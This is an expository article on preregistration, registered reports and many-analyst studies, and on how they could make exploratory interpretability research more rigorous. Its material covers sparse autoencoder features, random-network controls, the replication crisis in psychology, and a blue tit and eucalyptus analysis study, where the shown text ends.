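# Preregistration and registered reports for exploratory interpretability research

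## Exploration, confirmation and why interpretability needs both

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped record of a hypothesis, the data that will test it and the analysis plan before running the test. It has spread furthest in psychology and the other social sciences, where many published findings failed to replicate. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, often by searching thousands of internal quantities for the few that seem meaningful. They need freedom to change course as they search, but that freedom also makes it easy to find patterns that are not there, which becomes a problem when they publish the results as established knowledge.

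### From a network to a labelled feature

Developers design a neural network's training, but no one plans the internal workings that training produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), describes a common way of working backwards from the finished network: break it into parts, describe what each part does, then check the description.

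Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model tells a hostile film review from a friendly one. As the model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the layer's activity. Single entries in the list rarely have a single meaning. The researcher therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity *x* as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

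x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction *d* is a feature, and the number *z* in front of it is how strongly the feature is active. On any given text, *z* is zero for nearly all features. The dictionaries are big. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

The researcher ranks the features by how closely they track the reviewers' verdicts and picks one near the top. The texts that activate it most strongly are complaints about dull plots, so the researcher labels it "disappointment". The last step is an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's activity. The researcher sets the feature to zero while the model reads more reviews and checks whether its output moves away from "negative".

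Everything up to and including the label is a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for often treating such hypotheses as conclusions, and they give reasons to distrust labels in particular. In one study of the language model BERT, annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from. The examples that activate a direction most strongly can also suggest a plausible label for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

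### Two modes of research

Exploratory research searches data or a model for patterns to generate hypotheses. Confirmatory research tests a stated hypothesis using rules fixed before the result is known. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) treat these as the ends of a continuum and point out that one study may contain both. Exploration should miss as little as possible, so researchers deliberately use their freedom of choice. In confirmation, they give up most of that freedom to let through as few false findings as possible. Interpretability researchers need exploration because nobody could name in advance which of 73,728 features responds to disappointment, but without confirmation they can't tell how many of the candidates they find are flukes.

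Presenting an exploratory finding as a confirmatory one is called HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". Suppose the intervention doesn't change the model's verdicts but makes its replies shorter, and the researcher then writes a paper about a feature for verbosity, as if verbosity had been the question all along. Lange and colleagues stress that this need not be dishonest, because people easily come to believe in hindsight that they expected what they found.

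Preregistration exposes HARKing more than it prevents it, because readers can compare the article with the plan if the plan was detailed enough. A registered report goes further because reviewers judge the plan and the journal accepts the article in principle before any results exist.

### The arithmetic of selection

If researchers test 10,000 features unrelated to sentiment for a correlation with the verdicts at the customary 5% level, about 500 will pass by chance. If 100 of the 10,000 are in fact related to sentiment and the test detects 80 of them, the other 9,900 will still produce about 495 false positives. About 86% of the 575 features that pass will then be false positives.

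The researcher will write about the best of the 575, and the best of many useless features looks good by chance. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03. The largest of 10,000 independent chance results is typically about four standard errors from zero, a correlation of roughly 0.13. On 1,000 new reviews, the same feature's correlation will usually be within 0.03 of zero, because its true correlation is zero and it ranked first only by chance.

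Selecting significant results also inflates estimates of real effects. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that, in the standard case of a normally distributed, unbiased estimate, the average size of the estimates that exceed some multiple of their standard error overstates the true effect. The overstatement grows as the threshold rises and, relative to the true effect, is largest when power, the chance of detecting the effect, is low. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a study of clinical trials, reports that at 13% power a significant result exaggerates the effect about 2.9 times.

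A stricter threshold would prevent almost all of the 500 false passes, but it would also worsen the exaggeration, as van Zwet and Cator note of such corrections in general. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, here giving one in 200,000, so a result must lie about 4.6 standard errors from zero to pass. The expected number of false passes falls from 500 to 0.05. However, a real feature whose true effect equals one standard error can then pass only if chance inflates the estimate at least 4.6 times, compared with about two times without the correction. Correction helps researchers decide which features are flukes, but to estimate the size of an effect, they need to measure the chosen feature again on data not used to choose it.

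### Choices that the correction does not count

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a more refined correction to a case much like the running example, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Enkhbayar built a decoy for each feature, with the same pattern of correlations but no information of its own about the verdict, and kept the 129 features that beat their decoys by a sufficient margin. The method aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%, so about 13 of the 129 at most. This guarantee depends on treating the features' activity as normally distributed, a rough approximation for quantities that are often exactly zero.

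Even taken at face value, the 10% covers only 512 features, in one layer, on one set of sentences, under one measure of importance. A researcher who tried four other layers first and reported only the fifth would report the same 10%. Five layers, two metrics and two prompt sets make 20 analyses. If each analysis has a 5% chance of producing any false findings, and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one produces a false finding is 64%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can work out how much lower without a list of what the researcher tried.

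A complete list of analyses often cannot exist, because it would have to include those the researcher would have run had the data looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem "the garden of forking paths", and it may arise even when a researcher runs a single analysis in good faith. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies the point to AI, where the options for prompt, model, sampling settings, retries and metric multiply one another and few of these choices have a principled default.

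The label is the hardest choice to correct for because it has no threshold. If "disappointment" fits the new reviews badly, "complaints about pacing" may fit them better, and the paper will then describe a feature for complaints about pacing. A plan that names the layer, metric, prompts and label beforehand allows only one analysis in the test, however many the researchers tried during the search.

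### The dead salmon

Neuroscience had an early warning that running many uncorrected tests can produce false positives. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each of 8,064 small volumes of the scan for a response, at a threshold of one in a thousand. They found 16 responses, some of them clustered in the brain cavity, when they would have expected about eight by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, none remained, even at a much laxer threshold. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues add that correction does not fix a separate error, which is that effect sizes are inflated in regions chosen for their large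 effects.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the field's equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They collect earlier reports in which most of the field's main methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. These methods include sparse autoencoders and the search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour. In a small demonstration, they also ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights. Several components of its activity correlated with sentiment, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity, predicted sentiment better than chance.

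*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), is the most relevant of these reports for a labelled feature. They fitted autoencoders to trained and randomised versions of the Pythia models, had a language model label the features, and scored each label by how well the language model could use it to recognise where the feature was active. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. So a good label score cannot show that "disappointment" is something the model learned.

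*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, however, found that autoencoders fitted to a trained model scored clearly higher than those fitted to a random one on most measures that use known labels, though only slightly higher on automated label scores. Heap and colleagues themselves found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few word fragments and did not grow more complex in later layers, as the trained model's did. These results suggest that the problem lies more with the label score than with the autoencoder. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They left the language model intact and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Passing an intervention test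 therefore does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found the model's own units.

The analogy with the fish is also imperfect. The salmon's signal was noise. A random network still passes on the words it reads, in scrambled form, and words such as "dull" really do go with bad reviews. A probe that finds sentiment there has found something true of the text, and the mistake lies in crediting it to the network's training. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove it. The comparison has to change, and Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on the trained network and on *B* randomised copies, with

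p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

They tried this with 20 random copies of BERT. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but in no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random copies. Part-of-speech probes were significantly better in the middle layers. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, and a single random copy that matches the trained model raises it to 9.5%. The sentiment result is therefore a reason to doubt the ordinary test against guessing, but only weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

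Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with stated uncertainty, and testing it against serious rivals. In the running example, a serious rival would be that the feature merely tracks the word "boring". The researcher first has to specify which questions about the model the explanation must answer, which explanations to compare, and how to measure error. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error. Méloux and colleagues think that several explanations usually tie in interpretability, so the evidence does not favour one over the others. For example, if two circuits can each produce a behaviour alone, either will pass as the explanation. The researcher makes all three specifications, so making them after seeing the results brings back the problem of forking paths. Méloux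 and colleagues list preregistration among the habits the field should adopt.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Testing a claim such as "this feature drives the model's verdict" requires prompts that the search did not use and an intervention on the model, because a feature that correlates with an output need not cause it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared association with causal effect in four language models, choosing features on one set of prompts and evaluating them on another. When they set single features to zero, predictions based on association got the direction of the effect right in 17–35% of the cases with any effect. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature's activity, got it right in 91–97%. The association-based figure is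 below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and that method predicts no change for any feature that is inactive at the last position of the prompt.

In one example, which they picked after the main analysis, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) likewise found in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that a higher statistical score often does not mean a stronger effect on the model's behaviour.

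An experiment on a model cannot settle a claim about the world, such as "this property predicts disease". Sharkey and colleagues hope that people will learn new facts about the world from models, because a system that predicts protein structures, or reads scans better than a radiologist, may represent something that nobody yet knows. They also mention image classifiers that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An intervention on the finger feature could confirm that it drives the output "fish", but this would teach us nothing about fish. Similarly, a feature in a medical model may drive the diagnosis but track the make of the hospital's scanner. Conversely, a property may predict disease well even though the model does not use it, and the result of an intervention would then wrongly count as evidence against a true claim.

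Lange and colleagues similarly distinguish, in statistics, between studies done to learn about a method and studies that use the method to learn about a disease. The test data for a claim about disease are new patients, preferably from other hospitals, whose diagnoses do not depend on the model. New patients are much harder to get than prompts. A researcher can write another thousand reviews in an afternoon, but more scans of the same patients add little, because a thousand scans of ten patients are, for most purposes, closer to ten observations than to a thousand.

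## Registered reports in psychology

### From failed replications to a new kind of article

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to support the existence of psychic ability. The paper appeared in a leading journal and used the field's usual methods, so psychologists who disbelieved the result had reason to doubt the methods. The doubts grew in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. On average, the replications found effects half the size of the originals. Fewer than 40% succeeded, according to *Replications of replications …* (2020), from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that campaigns for research reform. Some critics blamed the failures on flaws in the replications, such as samples that were too small, but later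 attempts to repeat the replications suggested that such flaws were not the reason.

The replication success rate depends heavily on how one defines success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) used thirteen methods to judge success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The researchers replicated only positive results. Selecting significant results inflates the original estimates, so they expected even real effects to appear somewhat smaller in the replications.

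In *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, Chambers and Tzavella (2022) blame conflicting incentives for much of the problem. Scientists learn to base their conclusions on the data, but journals, funders and hiring committees reward clear, novel, positive findings. A researcher whose data contradict the hypothesis can rewrite the hypothesis to fit, as Bem once recommended, or can run many small studies and publish the most persuasive ones.

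Medicine had already tried registration as a remedy. A 1997 US law required researchers to register clinical trials, and by 2005 leading medical journals would not publish unregistered ones. But registration did not require journals to publish disappointing results. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal had suggested that referees judge a study by its procedures alone, and a parapsychology journal worked roughly this way for 17 years, until 1992, almost unnoticed by other scientists. In 2012 editors at *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* independently proposed the modern registered report, and both journals offered it from 2013. The Center for Open Science began awarding badges for ordinary preregistration in 2014, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote their review, 295 journals offered registered reports and 81 of them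 had published 483 completed ones.

### From plan to publication

Suppose a psychologist suspects that background music makes people remember fewer words from a list. In a registered report, reviewers see this idea before the psychologist has tested anyone, whereas in an ordinary article they would first see it together with the results. *Reviewer and Author Guidelines*, a template that any journal may adapt, describes this process, which has two stages.

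The Stage 1 manuscript contains an introduction, the methods and any pilot data. The methods must be detailed enough for another researcher to repeat the experiment without asking questions. They include the rules for excluding participants or individual answers, which authors often forget and which are hard to change later without introducing bias. Each hypothesis needs its own test and a statement of what each possible outcome would mean. If a choice depends on the data, authors write it as an if-then rule, for example that if recall scores are heavily skewed, they will compare ranks instead of averages.

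Authors who use significance tests must plan for at least 90% power. For a comparison of two equal groups at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 21 / d²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If a small pilot suggested a difference of 0.5, the psychologist would need 84 people per group. But pilot estimates are unreliable, and published ones tend to be too large, so the guidelines require authors to plan for the smallest effect that would matter. If that is 0.3, each group needs about 233 people, almost three times as many. Authors may instead use a Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under the other. They must then be able to keep collecting data until the ratio reaches at least 6 in either direction, or justify a maximum sample size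 at which even an inconclusive result would interest the field.

A non-significant result would not show that music has no effect, because the experiment might have missed it. A psychologist who wants to draw that conclusion must plan a test for it, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect as large as 0.3.

An experiment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The participants may have ignored the list, or the list may have been so short that everyone remembered all of it. Authors therefore specify outcome-neutral checks, which show whether the experiment could fairly test the hypothesis, whatever the result. One such check is a positive control, which tests for an effect that should appear if the procedure works. For example, the psychologist could present some words twice and predict that people will remember them better than words shown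 once. If that effect does not appear, a null result for music means little. The checks must be independent of the main hypothesis, or authors and editors could use them to discard results they dislike.

Reviewers assess the importance of the question, the reasoning behind the hypothesis, the soundness and detail of the methods, and the planned checks. They usually ask for changes, which the authors can still make because the experiment has not begun. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the article whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan, the checks succeed and the interpretation fits the evidence. The authors then deposit the plan in a repository, sometimes under embargo, and start collecting data.

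If something goes wrong during the study, authors must consult the editor before data collection ends. The editor may allow a minor change, which the authors report in the article. For a larger change, they must go through Stage 1 again. Authors can withdraw, but the journal then publishes a short notice with the abstract and the reason, so there is a public record of the abandoned study.

At Stage 2 the authors add the results and discussion. They may not change the hypotheses and may make only small corrections to the introduction. The reviewers check whether the outcome-neutral tests succeeded, whether the authors followed the procedure and whether the conclusions follow from the results, but they may not reconsider whether the study was worth doing. Chambers and Tzavella write that even if reviewers notice a flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1, the usual remedy is a paragraph in the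 discussion. Chambers handles registered reports at three journals, and none of them had rejected one at Stage 2.

Authors can still explore their data. If the psychologist notices that music hurt only the people who play an instrument, the finding goes into a separate section headed "Exploratory analyses", with its own justification, and the main conclusion should not rest on it. The guidelines do not normally allow plans for exploratory analyses at Stage 1, on the grounds that a vague plan would blur the boundary between registered tests and exploration. Authors who can specify an analysis precisely should register it as a test, and otherwise should wait until after Stage 1.

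Registered reports can also use existing data if the authors give evidence that they have not had access to them, such as a signed statement or a letter from whoever controls the data. These assurances are harder to rely on when anyone can download the data.

Stage 1 review typically delays research by several months, which is hard on researchers with short contracts, and ethics committees may demand changes to a plan the journal has just approved. Chambers and Tzavella also say that registered reports were designed for testing hypotheses and do not make purely exploratory work more robust.

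### More null results and better ratings

If journals usually filter out negative results, registered reports should contain more of them. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports in psychology that they had found by November 2018 with 152 ordinary articles, drawn at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". Ninety-six percent of the ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

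The 96% is hard to explain without some kind of filter. If a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, and studies have 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the expected share of positive results is

0.90*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90% power would produce positive results only 90% of the time, and many psychology studies have far less power. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which raises the figure somewhat, but they applied the same rule to both groups. The 44% positive rate in registered reports would correspond to about 46% of the hypotheses being true.

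Three things besides the format might have lowered the registered reports' success rate. Authors who know that the journal will publish any result may choose riskier hypotheses. Researchers who volunteer for the format may be unusually careful, and might have reported just as many null results in an ordinary article. And many registered reports are replications, often of findings that people already doubted. Replication cannot account for the whole gap, though. In a larger sample that Chambers and Tzavella describe, about half of the hypotheses came from original studies. If those had succeeded 96% of the time, the overall rate would have been about 48% even if every replication had failed. We cannot tell from these data how much of the gap comes from the format and how much from the people and hypotheses it attracts.

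Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers in psychology and neuroscience, with some of the signs of each paper's format hidden. Each reviewer rated a pair of papers on 19 criteria. On average, the registered reports scored higher on all 19. The differences were large for methodological rigour and overall quality, but too small to distinguish from chance for novelty and creativity, which some researchers had feared would suffer if the plan was fixed in advance. Reviewers who had said they were neutral or sceptical about the format gave similar ratings.

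The ratings are opinions about papers, and a reviewer who values careful planning will admire a carefully planned study. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) also makes clear that the study was observational, so better researchers may choose the format more often. The Center promotes registered reports and employed several of the study's authors. Still, the result counts against the fear that the format makes research dull, because a large loss of novelty should have shown up in the ratings.

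A more objective measure is whether other people can reproduce the published numbers from the published data. Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis in which this was possible for 57% of 35 registered reports with open data and code, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in an earlier analysis. Here too, early adopters may already have been more careful.

A randomised trial could separate the effects of registered reports from differences between the researchers who choose the format and those who don't. Researchers would submit their proposals, and a random subset would go through Stage 1 review. Nosek and colleagues (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a trial of registered reports to the US National Science Foundation. A randomised trial would still have to track abandoned studies, or it would compare only completed ones.

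### Preregistration without peer review

Most preregistered studies differ from registered reports in that nobody reviews the plan and journals decide whether to publish after seeing the results. The evidence that this kind of preregistration helps is weaker than the evidence for registered reports.

The most careful comparison paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others. The preregistered studies had all earned a badge or a prize for preregistration, and the researchers left out registered reports. To find a match for each study, they searched a list of papers whose references overlapped with its own and took the first one from the same year that had new quantitative data and no sign of a registration. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors.

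| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (transformed correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in effect size or in serious statistical errors, which were rare in both. The preregistered studies had significantly larger samples and were significantly more likely to justify the sample size with a power analysis.

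Conway had cited this comparison in an earlier attack on preregistration. In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, Conway (2026) reviewed the evidence that defenders sent in response and moved slightly towards their position, but still would not give preregistration a central place in science.

The comparison is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that preregistration has no effect on selective reporting. The 99% confidence interval for the first row is wide. If 68% of results in the other studies are positive, the true figure for preregistered studies could be between roughly 55% and 79%. The researchers also had to count differently in the two groups, because only the preregistered studies had a plan. For those, they looked up the result for each planned hypothesis. For the others, they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor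 ones that may not have been regarded as hypotheses. This probably explains why they found 68% positive results in ordinary papers when Scheel and colleagues, who looked only at the first hypothesis, found 96%. If minor tests succeed less often, the method could have hidden a real difference.

Two earlier comparisons found fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in other studies, with 64% against 79% in Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and 48% against 66% in Toth and colleagues (2021). Both included registered reports in the preregistered group, so neither comparison isolates the effect of preregistration alone. Preregistration may restrain the researcher, but it gives a journal no reason to accept a null result. The larger difference seen with registered reports could therefore come mainly from the journal's promise to publish.

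### What plans leave open

A preregistered plan can restrain the analysis only where it is specific and the researchers follow it. Between 2024 and 2026, the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published research, examined both conditions at *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarizes reports by 67 teams on 64 articles published in 2024 and 2025, about 44% of the eligible articles.

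Fifty of the 67 reports concerned articles with at least one preregistered study. Eight of these articles followed their plans exactly, and the other 42 (84%) deviated from them at least once. In 17 of the 50 (34%), the authors disclosed none of the deviations.

The 84% figure counts articles with a deviation of any size, so dropping a minor questionnaire counts the same as replacing the main outcome. The most common deviations were in the design or in which parts of it were reported, followed by changes to the statistical model. Either kind can be harmless or can be what preregistration is meant to expose. Readers can judge only the deviations they know about, so the 17 undisclosed cases are more worrying than the 42.

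The plans were good on the basics. More than nine in ten named the hypotheses, the main outcome and predictor, the statistical model, the sample size and the rules for including participants. They were much vaguer about other choices:

- Just over half listed the control variables, the other factors that the model would adjust for.
- Fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data.
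- A minority covered robustness checks or analyses of subgroups.
- Fewer than one in ten included a correction for testing several hypotheses.

Authors can follow such a plan exactly and still have many analyses to choose from. Three optional control variables and two ways of cleaning the data give 2³ × 2 = 16 analyses that fit the plan. If the plan has no rule for multiple tests, an author with five outcomes can report whichever one was statistically significant.

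Other researchers had the most trouble reconstructing the steps that plans tended to omit. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final dataset, but 28.4% from the raw data. Only 46.3% of the articles came with complete raw data, and the same share came with complete cleaning scripts. If neither the plan nor the published files show how the raw data became the final dataset, readers cannot tell whether the authors chose those steps before or after seeing the results.

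Registered reports should do better because reviewers demand these details and editors must approve changes. But readers can check this only if they can see the approved plan. Chambers and Tzavella report that in 2018 only half of 70 journals that offered the format required authors to make the plan public. By the time of their review, 87% of 213 journals either required this or published the plan themselves.

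### A retracted paper on rigour

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published what looked like strong evidence for the whole programme of reform. Protzko and colleagues coordinated four laboratories, which discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them, using large samples, preregistration and open materials throughout. They reported that 86% of the replication attempts succeeded, far more than in earlier projects, and credited these rigorous practices. Several members of the team were prominent reformers, including Brian Nosek, the director of the Center for Open Science.

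The article stated that the researchers had preregistered their analyses. They had preregistered the individual experiments, but not the central analysis of how often the effects replicated. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the article with the project's public files and found that the project had set out to study a different question, whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment. They also pointed out that every laboratory had used the same practices, so there was no comparison group to show whether those practices had caused the high success rate.

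While the journal investigated, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman remarked on the irony of leading advocates of open science failing to preregister their own paper, according to a 2024 report in Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam. The journal retracted the article in September 2024. Its notice listed the false statement about preregistration, the misstatement of the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that the preregistration statement was wrong but said the mistake was unintentional, and they disputed some of the editors' other concerns.

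The case shows that the word "preregistered" guarantees little when nobody reads the plan. The authors, reviewers and editors all allowed the statement to be published. Critics could refute it because the project's records were public and dated. The retraction does not show that the 16 effects are false, or that large samples and open materials don't help.

### Does a date make a test severe?

Some critics object to preregistration in principle. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argued that psychology's main weakness is its theories, and that fixing an analysis in advance does not improve them. Many of these theories are so loosely connected to the statistical models that test them that neither a positive nor a negative result is much evidence for or against them. A believer in psychic powers could preregister the prediction that people will guess hidden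 pictures slightly better than chance. If the prediction came true, preregistration would rule out some kinds of cherry-picking, but the theory would still not explain how anyone could do it.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how capable it was of proving the prediction wrong. In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) replies that this depends on what severity means, and contrasts two philosophers' accounts of it.

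For Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed, or done less well, had it been false. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including what the researcher would have done with other data. A false hypothesis passes a single planned test at the 5% level at most 5% of the time, so the test's severity is at least 95%. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and reports any success, the 64% chance of a false finding worked out earlier reduces the severity to 36%. A published article may look the same in both cases, but a preregistered plan helps readers tell them apart. Rubin accepts that preregistration may help with this kind of severity.

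For Karl Popper, severity was a relation between statements:

severity = p(e given h and b) / p(e given b)

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *e* the evidence and *b* the background knowledge accepted by everyone for the test. If the hypothesis makes a result 90% probable and background knowledge alone makes it 10% probable, the severity is 9. If the result was 90% probable anyway, the severity is 1 and the test was worthless. The formula doesn't include the date of the prediction or the researcher's motives. Popper demanded sincere attempts at refutation, but Rubin reads this as a rule about the test itself, which should check a surprising prediction, ideally one that a serious rival theory rules out. Anyone can assess that from the published argument. Popper expected individual scientists to be biased and relied on their colleagues to criticise them.

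Rubin is right about the formula, but readers still have to know what to put into it. In the example from the arithmetic of selection, 10,000 useless features are tested on 1,000 reviews. The chance that a particular feature will correlate with the verdicts by four standard errors or more is about one in 16,000. If the hypothesis made such a result 90% probable, the severity would be about 14,000. But if the evidence *e* is that the best of 10,000 features correlated this strongly, background knowledge alone makes it about 47% probable, and the severity cannot exceed about 2. Readers who do not know about the other 9,999 features will use the wrong probability. Rubin would answer that Popper's measure does not depend on how a researcher selected the evidence, and that further criticism and testing will expose a bad hypothesis. This is a reasonable answer where tests are easy to repeat and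 journals welcome the results, but in psychology many weak findings stood for years before anyone published a replication.

Rubin's second argument applies even to Mayo's account. Defenders often describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", because following a bad plan can make a study worse. Suppose the music experiment produces skewed scores that nobody foresaw, and the psychologist switches to a better test. In other runs, the data would have prompted other changes. Mayo's severity depends on how often the procedure would go wrong over many such runs, and nobody can calculate this when the changes depend on data that never occurred. Rubin concludes that a plan that permits such deviations makes severity no more transparent than having no plan.

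The first part of this is correct, and it is a good reason to write likely changes into the plan as if-then rules, or even to register the analysis code, as Lakens has proposed. The conclusion goes too far, because authors can report the planned analysis alongside the changed one. In the comparison of 193 pairs, for example, the researchers realised after registering their plan that it treated predictions of no effect unfairly, so they left those predictions out. They also reported the analysis as planned. The p-values were 0.96 and 0.98, so readers could see that the change made no difference. Without a plan, readers would not have known to ask for a second analysis.

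Szollosi and colleagues' objection is harder to answer, because making a test more transparent does not improve a theory that predicts too little. Lakens's defence concerns how tests are evaluated and does not promise better theories. Registered reports help somewhat more, because Stage 1 reviewers must judge the reasoning behind a hypothesis and can reject it before anyone collects data. Scheel (2020), in *Registered Reports*, argued that a hypothesis upheld in this format has survived a process that is very good at finding flaws. This is plausible for flaws in the method, but reviewers who share an author's weak theory may approve a test of it without noticing how little they could learn from the result.

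## Many-analyst studies in ecology and the social sciences

A registered plan usually specifies one analysis for each hypothesis. Stage 1 reviewers can judge whether that analysis is sound, but they cannot tell from the plan whether another sound analysis of the same data would produce the same result. Many-analyst studies measure how often the results match.

### One dataset, many teams

In a many-analyst study, the organisers choose a dataset and a question and recruit independent teams of researchers. Each team is free to follow its own approach. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* identifies this freedom as the defining feature of the design. The organisers then convert the results to a common scale and compare the effect sizes and the teams' conclusions. All the teams start from the same data, so any disagreement comes from what they did with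 it.

In the best-known example, *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. A ratio of 1 would mean skin tone made no difference, and 2.93 means dark-skinned players had almost three times the odds of a red card. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. Other participants had reviewed each analysis without seeing its result, so even the extreme estimates had been through something like peer review.

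In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had performed a decision-making task, and asked them to test nine hypotheses about the brain's responses. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on a given hypothesis. Some of the disagreement came from the choice of software and from how teams smoothed the images and corrected for multiple tests, but much of it had no identifiable source.

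### Blue tits and eucalyptus seedlings

In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) applied the many-analyst design to ecology and ran the study as a registered report. They recruited 174 teams, totaling 246 analysts, to analyze two unpublished datasets.

The first dataset came from an experiment in a wood near Oxford. Researchers had moved newly hatched blue tits between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller, then weighed and measured 3,720 chicks two weeks later. The teams had to say how much sibling competition influences the chicks' growth. The second dataset was a survey of 351 plots at 18 sites in Victoria, Australia, and the question was how grass cover influences the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Both questions left the teams many choices about the analysis. A blue tit team could measure growth by weight or by leg length, count siblings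 at different ages, leave out some chicks, and choose which of many other variables to adjust for.

Gould and colleagues converted each result to a correlation *r* and then to Fisher's *z*:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

*z* has no upper limit, but for weak correlations it is almost the same as *r*. The blue tit average of −0.35, for example, corresponds to a correlation of −0.34.

| | Blue tits | Eucalyptus |
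|---|---|---|
| Usable effects | 131 | 79 |
| Average *z* | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Range of *z* | −1.55 to 0.38 | −4.47 to 0.39 |
| Significantly negative | 93 | 15 |
| Not significant | 36 | 53 |
| Significantly positive | 2 | 11 |

Of the 74 blue tit teams, 37 concluded without reservation that chicks with more siblings grow less, 27 concluded the same with reservations, and ten found mixed effects or none. Their estimates of the effect's size were spread almost continuously from −0.93 to 0.19. The 63 eucalyptus teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Thirty-one found no relationship, 18 concluded that grass reduces the number of seedlings, six concluded that it increases the number, and eight reported a mixture. For a plot with middling conditions, the teams' models predicted from 0.04 to 44 seedlings, even after Gould and colleagues had removed the most implausible predictions.

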